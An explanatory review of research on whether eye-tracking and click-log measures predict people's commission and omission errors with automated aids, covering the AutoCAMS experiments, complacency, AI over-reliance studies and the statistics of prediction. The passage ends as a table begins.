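# Gaze metrics as predictors of commission and omission errors with automated aids

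## What are commission and omission errors, and how could gaze predict them?

An automated aid is a system that detects, diagnoses or recommends while a person remains responsible for the decision. Examples include cockpit alerting systems, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and chatbots that people consult before answering a question. The person can often check the aid's output against source data, meaning the readings, images or documents needed to decide correctly. Checking takes time, and most aids are right most of the time, so people don't always do it. Psychologists and engineers have studied the resulting errors since the 1990s, first in aviation and process control and later in medicine and work with AI.

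Eye trackers are cameras that record where on a display a person is looking. If people make errors because they do not look at the source data, these records should separate likely errors from unlikely ones. Whether they do depends on the type of error, how much looking the task required, and what "predict" means.

### The two errors

A commission error is following an automated aid's recommendation although it is wrong. Suppose an operator runs a cooling circuit with an aid that diagnoses faults. The aid reports a leak at a valve, but the flow reading two panels away is normal, which would be impossible if the valve were leaking. The operator closes the valve anyway and stops the circuit unnecessarily. An omission error is failing to notice or act on an event because the aid did not flag it. Suppose the valve later does leak and the flow drops, but the aid doesn't report it. The operator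 carries on with paperwork and doesn't notice the leak.

Looking at the same flow reading would have prevented both errors. On Monday, the alert gave the operator a reason to verify the aid's output, meaning to check it against the source data before accepting it. On Thursday, nothing prompted a check, so only a habit of glancing at the flow reading every so often would have helped. Researchers can therefore measure gaze from the alert for a commission error, but for an omission error they have to start from an event the person doesn't know about.

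The "because" in the second definition is also hard to establish, since people miss events and reach wrong conclusions even without an aid. To attribute an error to the aid, an experimenter needs either a comparison group that works without it or a record of what each person thought before the advice appeared.

Terms vary between literatures. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, use "omission" for a failure to act on an accurate signal, which is close to the reverse of the Thursday case. Recent work on AI mostly refers to over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance roughly matches commission error. Neither term fits the Thursday case unless an aid's silence counts as advice that all is well.

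In current experiments with AI, the reported rates at which people follow wrong advice range from about 20% to about 80%. Much of that spread probably comes from researchers counting different things.

The high figure comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, who let people consult a chatbot while they answered reasoning questions. In an experiment with 359 participants, people followed the chatbot's correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Those percentages cover only trials on which a participant chose to open the chat, as Shaw explained in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People who open a chat presumably want an answer from it, so the figure is weak evidence about those who would have worked alone.

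In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable while showing them AI advice that was right on 75% of trials. When the advice was wrong, participants agreed with it on about 56% to 65% of trials, depending on how much of the AI's reasoning they were shown. But each participant gave only one answer per car, so these rates don't separate mistakes caused by the advice from those participants would have made without it.

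*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the advice itself. It pools 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgments, from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When a person's first answer was correct and the AI then contradicted it, people switched to the wrong answer about 20% of the time. Such conflicts made up 13% of all cases, so wrong advice overturned a correct answer in under 3% of decisions. However, an operator who hears an alarm has usually not committed to an answer beforehand, so the two higher figures may be the better guide to that situation.

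All these figures measure what people decided, not what they looked at. Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car, so everyone had time to study the photographs and specifications. But the answers alone cannot show whether the people who agreed with wrong advice used that time to check it.

### Automation bias, complacency and attention

Researchers call the tendency behind these errors automation bias or complacency. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s to describe using an aid's output as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. The term grew out of studies of decision aids and covers both commission and omission errors. Complacency grew out of studies in which people monitor an automated process while doing something else. Its definitions differ, but Merritt and colleagues find that most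 share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of where people direct their attention. On their account, when an aid works well for a long time, people learn that checking it rarely reveals a problem. They give more attention to competing tasks and less to the source data. This does no harm while the aid is right, and each uneventful hour strengthens the habit. When the aid then gives a false diagnosis or misses a real fault, the person who could have caught the error is attending to something else.

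Complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to do, which is some evidence for this account. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people doing several tasks at once became most complacent when the automation was highly and constantly reliable. When people had only the automated task to watch, its reliability made no difference. If complacency came only from trusting the automation, one would expect reliability to matter in both conditions.

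Poor judgment could also explain errors, at least those of commission. The operator on Monday might read the flow value, notice that it contradicts the alert, and still conclude that the aid is right. If inattention is the main cause, people who err should have looked less at the contradicting data than others did, but if poor judgment is the main cause, their gaze may be no different. Parasuraman and Manzey did not claim that attention explains every case, and good evidence shows that people sometimes look straight at the decisive reading and still miss what it means.

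### What an eye tracker measures

When a person looks over a display, their eyes jump from spot to spot, pausing between jumps, typically for a few tenths of a second. Researchers call each pause a fixation. Only the centre of the visual field is sharp enough for reading small text, so a person generally has to fixate a number to read it. To analyse fixations, researchers divide the display into areas of interest, such as one gauge or one paragraph, and measure gaze separately for each.

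Suppose that on Monday the operator looks at the alert for the first 4 seconds, at the flow reading for 0.3 seconds, at the alert again, and then at the flow reading for another 0.5 seconds before closing the valve. A complete check would also include the pressure and the tank level, which the operator never looks at.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in an area of interest | 2 on the flow reading |
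| Mean fixation duration | Average length of those fixations | 0.4 seconds |
| Dwell time | Total time that gaze stays in the area | 0.8 seconds |
| Time to first fixation | Time from the alert or event until gaze first lands in the area | 4 seconds |
| Share of needed areas fixated | Areas fixated at least once, divided by the areas that the check requires | 1 of 3 |

None of these metrics measures checking alone. Fixation count and dwell time both increase with the time a person takes to decide, so a low value may only mean that the person decided quickly. Dividing by total time helps, but then a long stare at the alert lowers the share for everything else. A long mean fixation can reflect either careful reading or confusion. Time to first fixation is undefined for people who never look, and an analyst who drops them from the data loses the clearest cases of not checking.

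The share of needed areas that a person fixates comes closest to measuring verification as defined above. However, someone must work out in advance which areas a proper check needs, and a glance of 0.2 seconds counts the same as a thorough reading.

Several of the most important studies did not track eye movements. In the process-control experiments on wrong diagnoses, for example, the readings stayed hidden until participants clicked on them, and the researchers logged the clicks. Information sampling, the share of the needed source data that a person opens or looks at, can therefore be measured by either clicks or gaze, but the two measures are not interchangeable. A click shows that someone opened a reading, but not whether they read it. Clicking also takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less on a click-to-open display than on an ordinary one. However, people rarely click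 on a gauge absent-mindedly, so a click is better evidence than a glance that they meant to check it.

### How much looking is enough?

Calling someone complacent implies that they looked too little, which requires a standard for how much they should have looked. For years, many researchers worked without one and inferred complacency from the error itself, counting people as complacent if they missed a failure or reacted too slowly. Merritt and colleagues rightly call this somewhat circular, because complacency cannot explain why a person missed a failure if missing it is what makes them complacent.

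Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that one has to compare a person's monitoring with the monitoring the task calls for, and that even someone who monitors optimally will miss events. For example, an operator with ten equally important gauges might look at each of them once a minute. If a fault shows on one gauge for 20 seconds and then disappears, the operator will catch it about one time in three. The misses are not due to complacency, because one person can't watch all ten gauges closely enough to catch every fault.

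Whether an operator should check an alert also depends on how long the check takes and what happens if a false alert goes unchecked. Suppose checking the flow reading takes one minute and a needless shutdown loses 500 minutes of work. If one alert in 100 is false, checking every alert takes one minute per alert and saves an average of five. If one alert in 1,000 is false, checking saves an average of only half a minute, so skipping the check is the better policy even though the operator will eventually commit a commission error. This calculation changes if a false alert could hurt somebody. Parasuraman and Manzey also acknowledged that shifting attention away from a highly reliable aid may be rational.

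Setting an actual standard is hard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models optimal looking in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated, and assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy in this model did not depend on how reliable the automation was, contrary to what the plant example suggests. By the model's measure, people in an earlier experiment who had constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. Yet they became more efficient during the session, when growing complacency should have made them less so. The same people might therefore count as complacent when judged by the failures they missed, but as improving when judged by how they used their attention. A standard developed for one task probably cannot be applied to another.

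Incomplete checking is easier to identify for commission errors, because the experimenter who built the task knows exactly which readings would confirm or refute the diagnosis after an alert. A person who opened only two of four such readings did not complete the check, but this doesn't show that skipping the others was unreasonable.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Studies that report that gaze "predicts" errors can mean quite different things by it.

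Some studies measure gaze during the failure, to see whether the operator looked at the flow reading between the false alert and the decision to close the valve. A strong link between not looking and making the error supports the attentional account, but it has limited practical use, because by the time the record is complete the error has happened or is about to. The link can also be close to trivial, because an operator who never saw the flow reading could not have known that it contradicted the alert.

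Other studies measure gaze in the minutes or trials before the aid fails. If operators who will miss Thursday's leak have already stopped glancing at the flow reading that morning, a system could in principle warn them in time. Predicting errors this early is harder, because a lapse of attention may begin only seconds before the failure.

Researchers can also measure a person's usual gaze, meaning how much they check across many sessions or tasks, and test whether people who check less make more errors overall. Such a link might guide training or staff selection, but it would not predict when a given person is about to err. A link found within persons would not identify who is error-prone.

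Much of the evidence on all three comes from the first-failure design, in which the aid works correctly for a long time and then fails once. There is good reason to use only one failure. Real aids fail rarely, and people who have just seen one fail become warier, so they would be in a different frame of mind for a second failure. How much warier they become also varies. Merritt and colleagues cite work in which people who thought automation was infallible lost more trust than others after it erred.

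When the aid fails only once, each participant supplies a single yes-or-no outcome, so forty people, each in the laboratory for perhaps an hour or more, yield forty data points. Worse, one outcome reveals little about how likely that person is to miss a failure. An operator who would miss such a failure every time looks the same in the data as one who would miss it half the time and happened to miss it in the experiment. Experiments with many failures avoid this, but after the first few, their participants know that the aid is unreliable.

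### Effect sizes, AUC and the baseline

Studies in this literature often report Cohen's d, which measures how far apart two groups are. It is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. If people who erred looked at the flow reading for 8 seconds on average and people who did not err for 10, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds in both groups, d is 2/4, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's h is a related measure for comparing two percentages. Shaw and Nave report an h of 0.81 for the gap in accuracy between people with a correct chatbot and people with a faulty one.

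A gaze metric can differ between groups on average and still predict individual errors poorly. To measure how well a metric predicts individual cases, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it ranks a random error case above a random non-error case. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a Cohen's d of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and a d of 0.8 to about 0.71. So even if dwell time shows a "large" effect (d = 0.8), someone using it to tell a random error case from a random non-error case would be wrong about 29% of the time.

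Accuracy, the share of cases that a predictor gets right, is easier to understand than AUC but also easier to misread. Suppose that 80 of 100 decisions are correct and 20 are errors. A predictor that ignores gaze and always predicts the more common outcome, "correct", is right 80% of the time. This accuracy is called the majority-class baseline. The predictor's AUC is 0.5, because it gives every case the same score and so cannot rank errors above correct decisions better than chance.

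Suppose people skipped the flow reading in 15 of the 20 errors and 20 of the 80 correct decisions. Predicting an error whenever someone skipped the reading would classify 15 errors and 60 correct decisions correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. This is lower than the 80% baseline from never predicting an error, but the rule has an AUC of 0.75 and detects three-quarters of the errors, while the baseline detects none. A gaze model with 80% accuracy may therefore be no better than the baseline, even though one with 75% accuracy may be useful. Readers need to know the share of errors in the data to interpret a reported accuracy.

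First-failure experiments usually have small samples, which adds further uncertainty. With 20 people who erred and 20 who did not, an observed AUC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.86, so the true value could be barely better than guessing or good enough to build a warning system on.

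## Do people who follow wrong advice look less at the source data?

Some do, but many follow wrong advice after opening all the source data they needed to refute it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that logged mouse clicks. Several newer studies recorded gaze while people received wrong advice, but mainly to measure other things, such as how long people look at the advice itself.

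### The AutoCAMS task

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the click experiments. Participants supervised AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure and three other quantities within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leak in a particular valve. The participant decides whether to order the repair that fits this diagnosis. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random times, so checking a diagnosis took time away from other work.

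The source data are tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and disappears after 10 seconds. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, worked out in advance what a proper check of each diagnosis requires. Checking a simple fault requires two readings, and checking a more complex one requires three or four. The most complex faults require two readings plus two test interventions in the system, because the readings alone could indicate either of two faults.

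The log therefore shows what share of the necessary readings a participant opened between the alarm and the repair order. This measures information sampling without eye tracking. In these experiments, a check is "complete" if the participant opened every necessary reading.

### The 2008 experiments

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely, even within this one task. Manzey and colleagues cite 21% for a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, and 75% for another the group published that year. They add that the people who erred had generally not checked the diagnosis properly, and that only a minority of those who opened all the necessary readings made the error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found that people checked more thoroughly if the aid had misdiagnosed a fault during their training. Merely warning people that it might do so had less effect.

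The 75% comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which reports it as 74%, or 17 of 23 participants. About 80% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to refute it. They had also checked less on the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, opening 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for people who later rejected the wrong diagnosis.

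Bahner and colleagues do not report a Cohen's d for this difference, but d can be estimated from their test statistic, F(1,21) = 15.01, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For two groups, d is the square root of F times the square root of (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 17 and 6 people, d is about 1.8, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.9. This is a very strong link, and it concerns behaviour before the error, not during it. But only six people rejected the wrong diagnosis, so the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.9.

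Before giving the wrong diagnosis, the aid had twice failed to raise an alarm for a real fault, so this was not a first-failure design. Half the participants had also experienced two such misses in training. This group opened more readings during quiet periods (about 19 per minute against 14) and made fewer omission errors when the aid first missed a fault in the main session (18% against 80%). But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did, and followed the wrong one about as often. They had apparently learned to distrust the alarm but still trusted the diagnosis.

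The two errors also seem fairly separate, since people who committed one were not measurably more likely to commit the other. Although the training raised both clicking and detection, people who caught the first fault the aid missed had not clicked measurably more beforehand than people who overlooked it. With 23 participants, these null results are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a general tendency to check little produces both kinds of error.

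### Errors after complete checks

The first experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper produced different results. Of 56 engineering students, 14 diagnosed every fault themselves and 42 had an automated aid. The aid came in three versions, with 14 students using each. One only displayed a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours and then got the next one wrong. The experimenters had warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

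Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was therefore not especially hard to identify, and the aid probably caused most of the 18 errors.

Incomplete checking could explain the error for only seven of these 18 students, because the other 11 had opened every necessary reading. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of necessary readings opened between students who followed the diagnosis and students who rejected it. But with around 20 people in each group, such a test reliably detects only large differences (a d of about 0.9 or more), so those who erred may still have checked somewhat less.

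Comparing the three versions of the aid doesn't support the simple account either. Students whose aid carried out the repair took about 21 seconds to order it after an alarm, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups. They also skipped more of the test interventions on the most complex faults. Yet five of these 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the other groups. Groups of 14 are too small to show that skipping steps did no harm, but the results showed no sign that it led to more errors.

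The students who erred did spend less time per reading they opened than the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, with F(1,35) = 12.13. The 35 error degrees of freedom imply that 41 of the 42 students entered this analysis, so the groups were probably 18 and 23. The formula above then gives 3.48 × 0.315, or a d of about 1.1. This is approximate because the test also adjusted for the version of the aid. A d of 1.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.89.

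The students who followed the wrong diagnosis and those who rejected it had spent the same time per reading in the earlier blocks, when the aid was right. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, those who followed it kept their usual pace, and those who rejected it slowed down. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who slowed down had noticed that the readings did not fit the diagnosis. If so, the extra time was largely a result of detecting the error, since someone who sees an unexpected flow rate will stop and think about it. Researchers could then use time per reading to tell that a person has noticed the problem, but not to predict who will miss it.

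Making people read more slowly would not necessarily prevent errors. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car study, participants agreed with most of the wrong advice despite a 20-second minimum. The time per reading in the click log may also include time the student spent thinking or recording carbon dioxide levels, which the log doesn't separate from reading.

### Why the results differ

The 2008 and 2012 results seem to conflict, since the amount of checking differed between those who erred and the others in 2008 but not in 2012. One likely reason is that the students in 2012 checked much more. With correct advice, they opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, with 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. In the 2008 experiment with the high error rate, participants opened only about 60% of the relevant readings. If nearly all the students in 2012 opened most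 of the readings, the number opened couldn't distinguish them very well.

The two percentages also have different denominators. Bahner and colleagues counted all readings relevant to a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues also counted these, but their main measure included only those needed for a complete check. In their first experiment, students learned which readings they could skip, so they opened fewer of the relevant readings as the session went on but the same share of the necessary ones. A researcher who counted only relevant readings would have recorded growing complacency, although the students' checks were as complete as before.

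This may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. People who opened only 49% of the relevant readings in 2008 most likely skipped some necessary ones, as did about 80% of those who erred when the wrong diagnosis appeared. Taken together, the results plausibly mean that incomplete checks account for many errors when people check patchily, and that other causes dominate when people check almost everything. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how much people check within one experiment and comparing the remaining errors.

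### What people could report afterwards

The 11 students who erred after complete checks might have understood the readings and trusted the aid anyway, or they might have looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues designed their second experiment to find out which. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other.

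The 88 participants, again engineering students, all used the version of the aid that carries out repairs. They were split into four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and the other two received 20. In one group of each pair, the aid had also misdiagnosed a fault at the start of the session. The table shows how many people followed the final wrong diagnosis.

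| Wrong diagnosis at the start? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened every necessary reading and five had. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened.

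Manzey and colleagues conclude that most of these errors came from a lack of attention, with people either not opening the readings or not processing them properly once open. If so, very few errors came from weighing the evidence and siding with the aid. I think that's the most plausible interpretation of the recall data, but the data come from only five people, who were questioned after making their decision. Someone who read the flow correctly, misjudged what it meant and then accepted the aid's diagnosis might later remember a value that fits the diagnosis.

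Manzey and colleagues also claim more than their data support when they call these cases "looking-but-not-seeing", because they recorded only clicks. Some participants may have opened a reading out of habit, because their training required it, and turned to another task while it was on the screen. A look-but-fail-to-see error in the strict sense requires a fixation on the reading, which only an eye tracker could have recorded.

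*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) is an earlier account of the same 88 people, so the two publications count as one experiment. It reports that only students who had passed a test of their fault-finding skills could take part, so the errors are less likely to have come from not knowing what the readings meant. This requirement may also help explain why the participants checked so much.

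### The effect of an early failure

The early wrong diagnosis cut the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. Manzey and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p < .03), but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p of about 0.05. The number of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference. Errors were, if anything, rarer after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, the opposite of what one would expect from Parasuraman and Manzey's account. But a two-hour session may be too short to form the habits that operators develop over years.

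Manzey and colleagues tracked trust and checking over time in the two groups that worked through the longer session. In the group with an early failure, trust dropped sharply, then recovered slowly as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, though it never reached the other group's level. Checking did not decline as trust recovered. This group opened 97.4% of the necessary readings across the session, compared with 92.0% in the group without an early failure (d ≈ 0.8). People can therefore come to trust an aid more without checking it less.

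The experimenters assigned participants to the groups at random, so the fall in errors is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison between people who made errors and people who did not. But it is evidence that the early failure reduced later errors, not that more checking did. The failure may have prevented errors by making people open more readings, or by making them read more carefully the ones they would have opened anyway. The click log can detect whether people opened more readings, but not whether they read them more carefully.

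### Why 13 of 29 errors is only half a test

In the two 2012 experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, 18 in the first and 11 in the second. Thirteen of them (45%) had checked incompletely, seven in the first experiment and six in the second. A system that warned people before they ordered a repair without a complete check would therefore have caught fewer than half of these errors.

Whether such a system would be useful also depends on how often it would warn people who were not about to err. Estimating this requires knowing how many of the 101 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had also left a necessary reading unopened, which Manzey and colleagues do not report. The number may not be small, because one contradictory reading can be enough to refute a diagnosis, whereas confirming one requires checking all the necessary readings.

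The next table shows how much the missing number affects the AUC and accuracy of a rule that predicts an error whenever someone checks incompletely. Always predicting the majority class would be 78% accurate.

| Incomplete checks among the 101 who did not err | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 88% |
| 16 | 0.64 | 75% |
| 45 | 0.50 | 53% |

In the best case, the AUC is only 0.72, because 16 of the 29 errors followed complete checks. In the worst case shown, people who did not err skipped readings as often as people who erred, so the rule is no better than guessing.

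The middle row is a rough guess based on how people behaved when the aid was right. They skipped about 3% to 8% of the necessary steps, depending on the group. If a typical check has three steps and an incomplete check omits one, between 8% and 24% of checks were incomplete. For 101 people, that gives about 16 incomplete checks. The true number could well be different, because people who noticed something odd may have opened more readings or stopped once they had seen enough.

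Manzey and colleagues remark that almost all participants without an early failure neglected verification to some extent, while only a minority of them erred. This remark covers the whole session, not the moment of the wrong diagnosis, but it suggests that incomplete checks were common among people who made no error. If so, a rule that flags incomplete checks would produce many false warnings.

### Studies that recorded gaze

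Eye tracking could show which of the 16 people who erred after complete checks had fixated the readings they opened. It would also let researchers study ordinary displays, where all the source data are visible at once without clicking. Such a study has to record gaze on the source data while the advice is wrong and compare people who follow the advice with people who reject it.

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, studied a related question but measured gaze on the advice rather than on the source data. Their participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a four-by-four grid to show how it would look from above or below. After a participant clicked four squares, an AI's suggested grid appeared beside the picture. Depending on the group, the suggestion was always correct, had a small mistake in four of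 ten trials, or had major mistakes in every trial. The analysis covers 347 trials from 35 people.

The gaze measure was the time participants spent fixating on the AI's suggestion, as a share of their total fixation time on the suggestion, the picture and their own grid. When this share was higher, more squares of the final answer tended to match the suggestion (r = .19 both for views from above and for views from below). Cao and Huang call this correlation strong, but it means that gaze accounts for less than 4% of the variation in agreement. Their calculation also treats each trial as independent, although each person contributed about ten, so the result is less certain than the p-values of about .01 indicate.

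Another problem with using this correlation as evidence on commission errors is that it pools right and wrong suggestions. Someone who solves the puzzle correctly alone will agree with a correct suggestion without having relied on it. Even in the group with major mistakes, about 49% of the suggested squares were correct, so a participant who ignored the AI and answered perfectly would still have matched it on 49% of squares. The actual match was 55%, which suggests that people in this group mostly did not copy the mistakes, so there may have been few commission errors for gaze to predict.

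Second, some participants may have looked at the suggestion for a long time because they were checking it. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 wrote that they solved the task themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's. The gaze measure also can't distinguish looking at the picture, which is the source data here, from looking at one's own unfinished answer. The share of gaze on the suggestion did not differ significantly between the three levels of AI accuracy, so it was not a clear indicator of whether the advice was good or bad.

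The same measure correlated somewhat more strongly with how much people said they had relied on the AI (.37 for views from below and .30 for views from above), but hardly at all with how much they said they trusted it (.04 and .07). It may therefore reflect how much people used the suggestion, for copying or comparison, more than whether they accepted it uncritically.

Later studies have tried to use gaze to estimate reliance during a task. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, aimed to assess a user's reliance halfway through a task, including for users whose data was not used to train the model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, built a gaze-based model of reliance from an AI-assisted monitoring task. They argue that task outcomes alone can hide whether users properly verified the AI's messages. The AutoCAMS log was meant to address the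 same problem.

Both models relate gaze to reliance rather than only comparing average gaze between conditions. But reliance is broader than commission error, because people who rely on a good aid are mostly following correct advice. A model could therefore estimate reliance accurately and still fail to identify the few times when someone is about to follow wrong advice.

In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded gaze while 54 people judged factual claims with correct, incorrect or no AI advice. They compared gaze between these conditions and used it to predict whether answers were correct. Each claim was either true or false, so a wrong answer after incorrect advice was always the one the AI had recommended.

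## Do people who miss unflagged events look less at the right place?

In the experiments that recorded gaze while an automated aid failed silently, people who overlooked the failure had generally looked less at the relevant part of the display than people who noticed it. The size of the difference is much less certain. Eye movements reportedly predicted about 75.6% of detections, but that could make them a good predictor or a useless one, depending on how many failures people detected. Some of the extra looking probably came after people had noticed that something was wrong.

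### How experiments produce omission errors

To study omission errors, an experimenter needs an event that the aid doesn't flag but that a person could notice by looking. One way is to have an aid that searches for targets miss one. For example, a person might supervise software that marks vehicles in video from several drones but leaves one vehicle unmarked, or a radiologist might use software that leaves a lesion unmarked. Another way is to have people watch an automated process that follows a rule and then breaks it. For example, the software might keep aircraft a set distance apart for ten minutes and then let two drift too close without raising an alarm.

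Blaming the aid for such an oversight requires a comparison with people working without it. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, made this comparison with experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers looked for conflicts between aircraft in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots and controllers share decisions. A reliable conflict-detection aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was inaccurate, however, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it.

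That comparison shows what controllers detected but not where they looked. Controllers with the aid may have looked less at the two aircraft, which could explain the result, or they may have looked just as much but thought less about what they saw. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to compare the gaze of people who detected an event with that of people who missed the same event.

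### Which place is the right one?

In the drone example, the right place to look is the picture with the unmarked vehicle in it. When people watch a process, the right place changes from moment to moment. Hasse, Grasshoff and Bruder (2012), in *How to Measure Monitoring Performance of Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*, tried to define it in advance for a simplified traffic simulation, in which the automation keeps a set of values close to their targets. They divided the monitoring period into four kinds of phase:

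- orientation, the first 12 seconds, when the display is frozen and people can study it
- anticipation, when someone who knows the rules can tell that the system is about to do something important
- detection, when the system does it
- recheck, when the operation finishes and people should make sure that it worked

For each phase, they listed the areas of interest that a person needs to look at, so the same area can be relevant at one moment and irrelevant a few seconds later.

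They recruited 90 participants aged 17 to 26 during the German Aerospace Center's regular selection of trainee pilots and controllers. Participants watched the automation for five minutes, then controlled the traffic by hand for another five. Those who had looked more at the relevant areas tended to keep the values closer to their targets afterwards.

| Gaze measure | Correlation with good manual control | Chance that the person who looked more also controlled better |
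|---|---|---|
| Share of fixations on relevant areas, whole monitoring period | .21 | 57% |
| Share of fixations on relevant areas, detection phases | .30 | 60% |
| Dwell time on relevant areas, orientation phase | .33 | 61% |

The percentages in the last column are converted from the correlations, assuming bell-shaped distributions. As with an AUC, 50% is chance level. These links are weak, and even the strongest leaves 89% of the variation in manual control unexplained.

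The true links may be even weaker. Hasse and colleagues took three gaze measures over the whole period and in four kinds of phase, which allows 15 correlations, but they report only three. Picking the largest of many correlations tends to exaggerate the links. Their comparison of good, moderate and poor performers on dwell time in the orientation phase had 2 and 61 degrees of freedom, which implies that it included only 64 of the 90 participants. They don't explain why the other 26 are missing.

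The automation in this experiment never failed, so nobody could have made an omission error by overlooking a failure. The experimenters had told participants that it controlled the traffic ideally. The experiment measured how ready people were to take over. That readiness still matters for omission errors, because they include failures to act. As *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains, people who only supervise a system may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response.

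The best gaze measure also seems to depend on whether the display is moving. Dwell time worked best while the display was frozen, and the share of fixations worked best during operations. Hasse and colleagues suggest that people benefit from studying a still picture at length, but do better in moving traffic when they look back and forth between objects.

Simple arithmetic supports the second part. Suppose two operators each spend a third of their time looking at the same gauge. One looks at it for 10 seconds and then away for 20, while the other looks at it for 2 seconds and then away for 4. If a fault shows on the gauge for 5 seconds at a random time, the first operator has a 50% chance of looking away the whole time. The second will always look at the gauge for at least one of those seconds. A researcher who measured only dwell time would find no difference between them, even though the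 first often misses short faults and the second has a chance to see every fault.

### What is 75.6% worth?

Hasse and colleagues planned to add automation failures to their simulation and turn it into a test for choosing pilots and controllers. Later studies from the same institute measured whether people detected failures. The largest, *What the eyes reveal* (Bruder and Hasse, 2020), recorded the gaze of 101 people monitoring an automated system that failed at irregular intervals. When people detected a failure, they had looked at the relevant information more often and more intensively, especially shortly before and during the failure. Bruder and Hasse state that eye movements predicted about 75.6% of failure detections.

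Two earlier publications describe the same pattern. Bruder, Weber and Hasse (2016), in *To look and (not) see*, found that the gaze of people who detected a failure differed from that of people who missed it. Hasse and Bruder, in *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection*, compared fixation counts, dwell time, mean fixation duration and time to first fixation in several time windows around the failure. They found that different measures mattered in different windows, but their summary doesn't include the length of the windows or the size of the differences. The three publications may share participants, so they can't be counted as three independent confirmations.

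The 75.6% most naturally means accuracy, the share of all failures for which the model correctly predicted whether the person would detect them. The relevant comparison is the majority-class baseline, which depends on how many failures people detected. That number is not in Bruder and Hasse's abstract or in the abstracts of the two earlier papers. The next table shows how 75.6% would compare with the baseline at several possible detection rates.

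| Share of failures that people detected | Majority-class baseline | Gain over the baseline | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
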